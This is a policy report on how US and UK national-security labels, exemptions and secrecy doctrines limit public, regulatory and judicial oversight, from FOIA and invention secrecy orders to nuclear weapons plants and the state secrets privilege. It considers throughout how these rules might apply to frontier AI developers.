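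Marking a record as controlled unclassified information does not currently let an agency refuse a FOIA request. The agency must still cite one of the nine exemptions, as an opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram points out. In June 2026 the Defense Department asked Congress to let the defence secretary withhold such information, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged four congressional committees to reject the proposal, arguing that such wide discretion would make it easier to hide embarrassing records.

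The proposal responds to a real problem, since an adversary can combine unclassified facts about a base or a weapon into something useful even though no single fact may justify classification. But Executive Order 13526 already lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals something that its parts do not. Under that rule, an official with classification authority has to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The proposed power would apply to records marked for quite different reasons, including privacy and procurement rules.

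### The British public-interest test

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two security exemptions, and the difference between them matters a great deal to a requester.

Section 23 covers information that came from, or relates to, a listed security body, such as the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ or the special forces. The exemption is absolute, so the public authority does not have to weigh the public interest in release. It also does not have to show that release would do any damage, so a department could withhold even trivial information, such as a GCHQ canteen menu. The intelligence agencies are outside the Act, so section 23 mainly protects what other departments hold about them.

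Section 24 applies to other information when withholding it is required to safeguard national security. The authority must also decide whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so a requester can accept that release carries some risk and still win by showing that the public has a stronger reason to know. Requesters cannot make an equivalent argument in US courts. Executive Order 13526 gives officials discretion to release properly classified information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage.

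A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. However, a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that the exemption applies. The tribunal can overturn a section 23 certificate if it finds that the information doesn't relate to a listed body, but it can overturn a section 24 certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for signing it. A section 24 certificate does not determine whether the public interest favours withholding the information.

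Different exemptions could apply to parts of a single file at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute belongs to a government department and is not one of the listed bodies, so the department would need section 24, or a non-security exemption, to withhold the institute's own test of a frontier model. If GCHQ had contributed a chapter, section 23 would cover that chapter whatever it contained. Departments may also cite the two sections as alternatives without saying which one applies, because confirming that section 23 applies would reveal that a security body was involved. An applicant may therefore not know whether they can argue that disclosure is in the public interest.

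### Overclassification and the odds of a successful challenge

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much classified information should be public. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, suggested that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read was overclassified. Both had seen many secret papers, but they were estimating from impressions, without a count.

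In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, which does not mean that the contents should have been public. The office also examined nine guides that tell staff what to classify and found eight deficient. Three of the eight either lacked specific reasons for classification or left too much to the user's judgment, which makes needless secrecy more likely.

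The military also has complaints about classification. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days*). An earlier Air Force notice described frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) was the first to report that Feinberg had ordered a trial of AI tools for classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, warned that such tools could also misclassify information faster.

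People who challenge an agency's refusal to declassify a record often succeed before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, but they may have to wait a long time. Anyone may ask an agency to review a classified record for release and, after two refusals, appeal to the panel, which is made up of officials from the main security departments and the National Archives. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals involving 33 documents. It disagreed at least partly with the agencies on 79 percent of the documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part, and upheld secrecy for the other 7.

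That rate probably overstates how much current secrecy is unjustified, since people appeal when they expect to win, and old secrets are easier to release. One set of papers concerned Laos in 1961 and another Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The appeals were numbered 2014-030 and 2015-002, which suggests that they had waited about a decade. Roughly 1,200 appeals were still pending. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need more than 80 years to clear them, although it closed another 44 on procedural grounds or because the requester gave up.

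The panel also heard one challenge from someone with authorised access to classified information at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark which portions were secret.

Paul Verkuil, a law professor, found in 2002 that federal district judges had reversed agencies in about 10 percent of freedom of information cases during the 1990s. That figure covers every exemption, and the rate for Exemption 1, which covers classified records, may well be lower because judges defer more to agencies on security. The figure also leaves out records that agencies release during a lawsuit to avoid a ruling.

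A document may stay classified even when the public interest in releasing it is strong. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board asks for priority treatment of a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings from the three years before the September 11 attacks. The summary remains classified against the stated wishes of the commission that produced it. Staff may also be fired for releasing too much, but they face no comparable risk for withholding too much. NOTUS reports in *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* that the office of the Director of National Intelligence fired two FOIA employees for releasing a declassified memo that contradicted the administration's claims about gang activity in Venezuela. The office would not discuss personnel decisions.

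### Secrecy orders on private inventions

Ordinary classification does not cover purely private work, but two older US statutes can make such work secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone seeks a patent. If the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention. Deliberately violating the order is punishable by up to two years in prison. An order lasts one year, but the government can keep renewing it (PolicyRisk, *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*).

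At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020, and lifted 40. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of the 2024 orders. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion among patent specialists, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal year 2025, but that number needs checking against the official table.

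Most secrecy orders apply to inventions with government backing (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), and people who take defence money can expect some secrecy. Orders on private inventors with no government support ("John Doe" orders) are harder to defend because they stop a citizen from speaking about his own work. The government imposed 43 of them in fiscal year 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. In 2018, the criteria agencies used to select inventions for secrecy were not public. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no inventor who had challenged a John Doe order on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment.

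An inventor may ask the agency to withdraw the order, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and seek compensation for the loss. But the inventor cannot show the invention to outside experts or potential customers to prove what it is worth.

In 2025 the Trump administration used this small programme to support a much broader national security label, which it relied on to end union rights at the patent office. The unions sued. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), a former Commissioner of Patents declared that secrecy work involves only a few dozen of about 10,000 employees. The same article puts secrecy orders at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications. That is too low for 2024, when there were 356 orders, but even that number would be only about six in every 10,000 applications.

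The Act probably covers little of what frontier AI developers most want to protect. It applies only when someone files a patent application, and a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not file one for it.

### Nuclear information that is secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act goes further. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data the government has not released about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Nobody needs to classify the information first, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". On the government's reading, even a physicist who works out a bomb design alone may not publish it.

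Under this rule, nuclear information is secret until an official decides that it can safely be released, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The argument for the rule is that a weapon design could cause harm before any official knew about it.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He worried that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which he considered a graver harm than wrongly restricting speech.

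While the magazine was appealing, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally suppress nuclear information that a private citizen worked out from public sources. The rule also has a practical weakness. If one outsider can assemble a secret from public material, others can too, and the lawsuit confirmed that Morland's account was worth suppressing.

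The statutory definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information and makes no exception for a computer's output. A developer whose safety evaluation tests whether its model can design a nuclear weapon could therefore produce Restricted Data. It would need the government's help to run the test and could not freely publish the results. No similar rule applies to tests of hacking ability.

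### What a company may withhold from investors

A company that sells shares to the US public must disclose the facts that matter to investors. The security exceptions to this duty are narrow, and people sometimes confuse them with one another.

A listed company must ordinarily keep accurate records of its transactions and maintain accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977, removes liability for breaching those duties when the company is cooperating with a federal agency on a national security matter. For example, an intelligence agency might hide a payment in a contractor's accounts. The head of the agency must issue a specific written directive under the President's authority, and the directive must set out the facts it covers. The directive expires after a year unless renewed, and the agency must send a yearly summary to the congressional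 intelligence committees. The section does not give a company general permission to mislead investors, and a company can't invoke it on its own.

A separate rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, bars companies from including classified information in their filings. A company that omits information for this reason must file a statement from the relevant agency confirming that the information is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending, so investors at least learn that something is missing.

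The newest exception lets companies delay disclosing a hack. Since December 2023 most listed companies have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They may delay if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances the Attorney General can add up to another 60 days, but only for national security risks. Any further delay requires an SEC order. In 2024 AT&T used the procedure after hackers stole call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T disclosed the theft in July, about three months after learning of it.

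Nobody appears to have publicly discussed using section 13(b)(3) or the cyber-incident delay for AI companies that plan to list their shares. Neither would let a developer hide a worrying safety test result from buyers of its shares, because a test result is not an accounting record and the cyber rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data.

The rule on classified information could matter more. Federal News Network reports that the June 2026 executive order on AI calls for a classified process to decide which models qualify for voluntary government review. If the government classified its assessment of a model, the developer would have to leave that assessment out of its prospectus. The developer's own tests would remain unclassified unless the government had a separate basis for controlling them. If those tests revealed a risk that investors would consider important,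 the developer would still have to disclose it.

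## Waivers from safety, environmental and liability rules

A security label can remove the duty to create records, in which case even full access to the government's records would not help a reviewer. In the United States, such a label can also let an agency make regulations without consulting the people they affect, limit what victims can recover from a manufacturer, or help move a nuclear reactor from one regulator to another.

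### Regulations made without public comment

To make a regulation, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and answer the important ones when it issues the final version. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 created this system, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Act exempts a rule from this process "to the extent that there is involved a military or foreign affairs function".

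An agency that uses this exception skips only the consultation. It still needs authority from Congress, and people harmed by the rule can still sue. But challengers often win such cases by showing that the agency ignored a serious objection, which is hard to prove if nobody could object before the rule was issued.

The words "to the extent" limit the exception. The Department of Energy relied on the exception for a rule that affected private guards at the nuclear weapons test site in Nevada. In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), a federal appeals court ruled that the exception did not apply, because the guards were civilians doing civilian security work. A reviewer should therefore look at what the rule regulates, since a connection with weapons is not enough for the exception to apply.

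Officials have tried to stretch the foreign affairs half of the exception much further. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that everything federal agencies do to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across US borders is a foreign affairs function. On that view, an agency could change its software export rules without asking software companies for comment. The determination does not bind the courts, which have often asked for evidence that public comment would cause real problems with another country.

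Some military rules need the exception, since an agency can't invite public comments on a proposal that reveals a secret. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended replacing the blanket exemption with one limited to those cases. Congress has not done so. The Act separately lets any agency skip comments for good cause, such as an emergency.

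### An environmental study that the public may not see

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In the 1970s the Navy decided to move ammunition on the Hawaiian island of Oahu to a new depot at West Loch, with 48 earth-covered magazines that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy concluded from a shorter assessment that the construction would do no significant harm, so it did not write a full statement.

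Local groups sued in 1978, saying the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident at its West Loch depot, which had three air facilities nearby. The Navy's regulations forbade it to confirm or deny that the depot held nuclear weapons. The appeals court tried to work around this rule by ordering a "hypothetical" statement, which would describe the effects of storing nuclear weapons there without admitting that the depot held any.

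In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected the compromise. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court reasoned that Congress had made publication of environmental impact statements subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so the Navy could withhold properly classified information and judges could not invent a new kind of document to replace the statement. The Navy still had to consider the environmental consequences if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, and Pentagon rules could be read as requiring a full statement for internal use. Building a depot that could hold the weapons did not trigger that duty.

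The Court then held that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny", because a trial would reveal whether the weapons were there. The Navy was still legally required to study the danger, but no outsider could find out whether it had done so.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but wrote separately because he thought the majority had understated what the law still required. The statute makes no exception for classified proposals, and the Pentagon's own regulations required staff to put secret material in annexes where feasible so that the rest could be published. An annex would work at a base whose purpose everyone knows, but it might not have helped at West Loch, where the presence of the weapons was itself the secret.

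### Liability protection for anti-terrorism products

A company that sells luggage scanners to an airport could face enormous claims if a scanner missed a bomb. This risk made firms reluctant to sell security technology for civilian use after the September 11 attacks, according to a Department of Homeland Security fact sheet (2016). Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies whose products the department approves as anti-terrorism technology.

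The Department of Homeland Security's first form of approval is called designation. Its *SAFETY Act Application Kit* tells sellers to register with a dedicated office, which they can also consult before applying. The department then weighs seven criteria, listed in the GTS Coalition's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012). These include whether the product works against terrorism and is ready for use, whether the seller faces extraordinarily large claims, whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without protection, and how much danger that would leave the public in.

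A designated seller must carry an amount of liability insurance set by the department, and cannot owe victims of a covered attack more than that amount. Victims have to sue in federal court and cannot obtain punitive damages. Petrone Risk's *SAFETY Act*, a consultancy's guide, adds that their compensation is reduced by whatever they receive from other sources. Under the department's regulations, only the seller can be sued, so buyers, such as an airport that bought a scanner, are protected too.

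A product that already has a designation can also be certified. The department must first find that the product will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe to use, according to a standard federal contract clause in CustomsMobile's *Safety Act Block Designation/Certification* (2009). A certified seller can invoke the government contractor defence, which can entirely defeat a claim over an attack. Victims can overcome this defence only by proving that the seller deceived the department through fraud or wilful misconduct when it applied. That may be difficult, because much of what a seller submits is confidential under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies*.

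These protections apply only to an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an attack was one. In October 2017 a gunman firing from an MGM-owned hotel in Las Vegas killed dozens of people at a music festival. The festival's security contractor held a SAFETY Act certification, and in 2018 MGM asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred the victims' claims against MGM as well, although the Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM later settled with the victims for about $800 million, so no court decided whether the Act barred their claims.

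The department approved 162 technologies between 2004 and August 2007, according to yearly figures in Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007). The department publishes its awards online, where a reviewer can look up a product and the period its protection covers.

The Act does not exempt a seller from other rules. For example, the Department of Homeland Security says a product containing a pesticide must still comply with pesticide law. The same applies to AI products. Evolv, which sells AI-assisted weapons scanners, had already received a designation when the Federal Trade Commission accused it in 2024 of exaggerating what its scanners could detect. Evolv settled the case.

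A frontier model would be less likely than a scanner to qualify for liability protection under the SAFETY Act. The Act covers technology made, modified or bought for the specific purpose of countering terrorism or limiting the harm it causes, and a general-purpose chatbot has no such purpose. Developers already sell their models without this protection, so they would also struggle to show that they need it. A cyber-defence tool built on a frontier model would have a better chance, though the tool's designation should not protect the underlying model when other customers use it.

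AI developers could also get liability protection without any security label. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would shield them from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers if they published technical information about their models.

### Reactors for AI data centres

AI data centres need a lot of electricity, and some of their owners want to get it from new kinds of nuclear reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States through a largely public process. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14299, which cites national security as a reason to build reactors under other regulators.

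The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) summarises an executive order as directing the Secretary of Energy to designate certain AI data centres as critical defence facilities. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), only directs the Secretary to "initiate the process for designating" data centres located at Department of Energy sites, or operated in coordination with them, "where appropriate". The order itself therefore did not designate any data centre as a defence facility.

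Designating a building as a critical defence facility under the Federal Power Act does not exempt the AI models inside it from any safety rule. The Act defines these facilities as critical to the country's defence and vulnerable to losing their outside power supply. If the President declares a grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order power companies to take measures that protect them. A company that trains commercial chatbots should not qualify for the designation merely because it rents land from a national laboratory.

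The change of regulator comes from a separate part of the order, which tells the Secretary to use "all available legal authorities" to approve privately funded reactors at sites the department owns or controls, for purposes that include powering AI. The goal is to have the first reactor running within 30 months, by November 2027. The order also sets aside at least 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for private projects that the department regulates, and tells the Army to have a reactor that it regulates itself running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. The order mentions the NRC only as a body to consult about exports.

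The President cannot remove the NRC's powers by leaving the agency out of an order. The department can operate many reactors of its own without an NRC licence, but in 1974 Congress gave the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors that supply an electric utility's system or that serve to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. A company that builds a new type of reactor to sell power to data centres seems to be showing that its design is suitable for commercial use. To stay outside the NRC's authority, the department would need to show that the reactor really serves research or defence, and it cannot do that by citing the order's national security language.

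People often confuse Executive Order 14299 with another order that Trump signed on the same day, which led to a pilot programme for experimental reactors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) describes that other order as "maximizing DOE's jurisdiction" (that of the Department of Energy) over reactor technologies still in development. By February 2026, companies in the programme were building several reactors outside the national laboratories, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). Two of them, Antares Nuclear and Radiant Industries, had announced that they had completed an important early step in the safety review. These projects show how the department regulates private reactors, but they are not evidence that Executive Order 14299 has produced a reactor for a data centre. The trade publication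 Weapons Complex Monitor reported a request for companies to build a data centre with its own power supply at the department's Paducah site in Kentucky.

The department rewrote its safety rules for the pilot reactors in private. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that the department had shared the new versions with the companies it was regulating but not with the public. The new rules were more than 750 pages shorter, about a third of their previous length. They cut security requirements, loosened groundwater protection and raised the radiation dose a worker must receive to trigger an official accident investigation. The department said that the changes removed unnecessary regulation without jeopardising safety, and that it had shared early copies as part of developing the rules. NPR said its copies were marked "Approved". The department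 published the rules after NPR filed a Freedom of Information Act request.

The number of deleted pages doesn't measure the effect on safety, since some of the text may have been useless. The department can change these rules without public comment because they are internal orders, so outside engineers had no chance to say which pages mattered.

In February 2026 the department also created a categorical exclusion for advanced reactors under the National Environmental Policy Act. Agencies use such exclusions for types of project that they believe normally do no significant environmental harm. A reactor that qualifies does not need an environmental impact statement, whereas the Navy at West Loch had to study a proposal to store nuclear weapons, even if it kept the study secret. Common Dreams' *'Making America Unsafe Again'* quotes the department as saying that its analysis of each reactor will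 draw on earlier reviews of similar technology. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that most of these designs have existed only on paper, so there is little experience to draw on.

Keeping a reactor under the NRC would not guarantee independent review either. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that more than 400 people have left the NRC since Trump returned to office. It also reports that Seth Cohen, a Department of Energy lawyer, told colleagues to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it to.

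### Self-regulation at the nuclear weapons plants

The Department of Energy has long regulated its own nuclear work. During the Cold War, private contractors ran government-owned plants that made nuclear weapons and the materials for them. The department and its predecessors set the production targets, wrote most of the safety rules and checked whether the plants followed them. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, says that the government shielded the plants from independent oversight to maximise production, and that workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm.

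Congress reached a similar conclusion about the workers in 2000, when it created a compensation programme and found that the government had put many of them at risk without their knowledge or consent. According to the documents it cited, officials had feared bad publicity, lawsuits and demands for hazard pay, none of which is a security reason. The programme has since paid out more than $20 billion.

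One of the plants, Y-12 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used mercury in the 1950s and 1960s to process lithium for hydrogen bombs. In May 1983 the department disclosed that it had lost or could not account for about two million pounds of the mercury. Some had run into a creek that flows through the town.

The federal Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required permits and inspections for hazardous waste, but the Department of Energy argued that its weapons plants were exempt. The 1976 Act yields to the Atomic Energy Act where the two are inconsistent, and the department claimed that they were inconsistent as a whole. For example, the 1976 Act let states inspect waste sites and demand information, while the Atomic Energy Act restricted access to weapons data. In its own waste order, the department followed the ordinary rules "to the extent practicable" but did not accept that they were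 binding.

The Justice Department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) disagreed, concluding that the plants were generally subject to the waste law and that the Energy Department had to identify a specific conflict with the Atomic Energy Act each time it wanted to be excused from a rule. A rule that would expose weapons data would not apply, for instance, but much of the chemical waste came from ordinary industrial processes such as electroplating and machining. The Justice Department also rejected the Energy Department's argument that its own orders counted as requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, which would have allowed it to create a conflict by writing an order.

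Two months later a federal court in Tennessee reached the same result in *LEAF v. Hodel*, brought by the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), the court held that the waste law applied to Y-12 and that the plant had broken the clean-water law by discharging pollutants without a permit. A Department of Energy report from the 1990s lists Y-12 as a registered hazardous-waste site. The plant continued to make weapons parts, so outside regulation of its chemical waste did not require the government to disclose weapons secrets. However, the waste law does not cover most radioactive material, which the department continued to regulate itself.

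If secrecy conflicts with the waste law, the President can exempt a federal facility in "the paramount interest of the United States". President Bill Clinton used this power in 1995 for a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste there. He exempted the site only from provisions that would have required it to disclose classified information to unauthorised people. A presidential exemption lasts a year unless renewed, and the President must report it to Congress and give the reasons. The exemption that the Department of Energy had claimed for its plants had none of these limits.

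### The Rocky Flats raid

On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, with a warrant to search for evidence of environmental crimes. The raid would have been unlikely if the Department of Energy had won its argument that the hazardous-waste law did not apply to such plants. In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten crimes under the hazardous-waste and clean-water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

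In 1991, after the raid, a federal court ruled that the department was still storing residues at Rocky Flats without the necessary waste permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991). The plant never resumed full production. The department finished cleaning up the site in 2005 at a cost of about $7 billion, several hundred times the fine.

Cleanup at other sites will take much longer. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, 177 underground tanks hold about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste. The Department of Energy estimates its total environmental liability at more than $500 billion.

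### An independent safety board and its limits

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to give independent advice on safety at nuclear weapons plants. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, it is the only federal agency that independently checks whether the Department of Energy adequately protects the public at about 100 defence nuclear facilities. The Board's staff can examine secret work, so it serves as a substitute for ordinary oversight. But the Board cannot issue binding orders, and Weapons Complex Monitor notes that the department does not have to follow its recommendations.

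The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot give orders, so it depends on access to information and on the attention its findings receive. Its founding law requires the Secretary of Energy to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to what it needs. In July 2026 the Board (2026) reported to Congress that the Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight of its requests in six months, and called its access problems the most significant in its history. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, the Board had been unable to review electrical testers that help protect the weapons from stray current.

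The department did not cite security for any of the eight denials. It said that some documents and meetings were internal or concerned decisions it had not yet made, and that others went beyond the mission of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board's staff had observed one of the closed series of meetings for a decade, although officials need room to discuss unfinished plans. In Nevada the department deleted from its reports whatever it considered unrelated to defence nuclear facilities, and the Board said that this removed information it needed to judge safety. Neugeboren (2026) adds in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board could not obtain schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases.

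The Board has also lost members. It should have five but has had only one, Patricia Lee, since October 2025, and the GAO had warned that this would leave it unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The White House can therefore weaken the Board by not nominating anyone, without changing the law. In April Lee (2026) asked the Secretary for a plan to meet the staff's access requests or a formal decision to deny them, but he had not replied by the time of the July report.

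The department has meanwhile been relaxing its own rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. The department says the project replaces attention to procedure with accountability for results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, partly because they feared the changes would end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. Without comparable reports, it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for results.

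The department has restructured the citizens' board that advises on the Hanford clean-up so that the White House, rather than local groups, picks its members. Cary reports in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the board will also stop advising the state and federal environmental regulators. The department says the new board will focus more on people who live near the site.

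### How far the comparison goes

The history of the weapons plants is good evidence against letting an organisation with production targets be the only judge of its own safety, but weaker evidence that secrecy caused the pollution. Many private factories with no security label also dumped chemicals in the 1950s, because the law allowed it and few people understood the harm. Secrecy probably did more damage later, when other factories needed permits and the weapons plants claimed to be exempt.

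The weapons plants are also an imperfect comparison for privately developed technology, including AI. The government owned the plants, was their only important customer and agreed to cover its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. A commercial AI developer can lose customers and be sued by people it harms, which gives it reasons to be careful that the plants' contractors lacked. But competition may push it to release a product before it has finished testing.

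When the weapons plants lost their exemption, they came under an existing waste law with permits, inspectors and penalties. Removing a security label from an AI project would achieve less where ordinary law requires no safety testing.

Investigators also had physical evidence. They could find mercury in the creek at Oak Ridge decades after the plant stopped using it, regardless of what its managers had recorded. If an AI developer deletes a model and its test logs, there may be nothing left to examine.

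## Asking a court to review the label

The group that sued over the Y-12 weapons plant could win without seeing any weapons data, because the main dispute was about which statute applied. A lawsuit is much harder to win when it depends on evidence that the government calls secret. The judge must then decide how much to defer to the government's claim of secrecy, and courts differ widely on this.

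### The state secrets privilege

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the report so he could check whether it contained secrets. When the Air Force refused, he treated negligence as proved and awarded damages.

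In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award and set out the procedure that American courts still use. The privilege belongs to the government, so a private company can neither claim nor waive it. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. If the other side badly needs the evidence, the judge should examine the claim more closely. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, even the most compelling need cannot overcome the privilege.

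The Court said that judges could not leave control over evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". It also said that a judge who is already persuaded of the danger should not insist on reading the document, even alone. The justices did not read the report in this case. They reasoned that a report on a flight to test secret equipment might well mention the equipment. They also reasoned that the widows could manage without the report because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The widows later settled for 75 percent of the original award.

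In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, discovered that the Air Force had declassified the report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret equipment without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash. The families went back to court, claiming the Air Force had deceived the judges.

Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, gives a reason to be careful about saying, as critics of the privilege often do, that the report contained no secrets at all. The report named the electronics squadron running the project and said that the work needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. Aldisert, writing for the appeals court that rejected the families' claim, thought it nearly impossible to know which details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years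 earlier. He also read the Air Force's privilege claim as covering the workings of the B-29 itself, as the widows' own lawyers had done at the time.

However, the families had to prove fraud. The court asked only whether the Air Force's sworn statements could reasonably be read as true, which is much easier for a government to satisfy than showing that a report needed to be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security* describes a book by Louis Fisher, who argues that the Supreme Court could have had a judge inspect the report privately. The judge might have blacked out the squadron and the altitude and given the widows the pages about the engine.

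### Two rulings from 2022

The CIA tortured Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure, at secret prisons abroad. Polish prosecutors were investigating his treatment in Poland, and he asked an American court to order two former CIA contractors to testify for that investigation. The CIA's director objected that any answer would confirm or deny that Poland had hosted a prison, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that it had.

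In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) sided with the government. It reasoned that confirmation by an insider removes doubts left by press reports and foreign judgments, and that foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA because they trust it to stay silent. A widely known fact can therefore still be a state secret. Seven of the nine justices accepted that the privilege covered the prison's location, and six voted to end the case.

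Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the CIA had already declassified its interrogation methods and the conditions in which it held prisoners. The contractors had testified in other proceedings using code names for the prisons, and he thought they could do so again. Code names would have done little to hide the prison's location in a case meant to help Polish prosecutors. But dismissing the case also denied those prosecutors an account of Zubaydah's treatment, which the government did not claim was secret.

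Gorsuch also cited a count by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the government had invoked the privilege 16 times between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021. Lawsuits over counter-terrorism after 2001 may explain part of the increase, and the count does not show how many of the claims were unjustified.

The day after the Zubaydah ruling, the Court decided a case about an FBI informant among Muslims in southern California. SCOTUSblog reports that three men, including an imam named Yassir Fazaga, accused the FBI of spying on them without a warrant because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a judge privately review surveillance material to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. An appeals court held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI v.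 Fazaga* (2022) explains that the justices unanimously disagreed. Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) notes that they relied on the fact that the statute does not mention the privilege.

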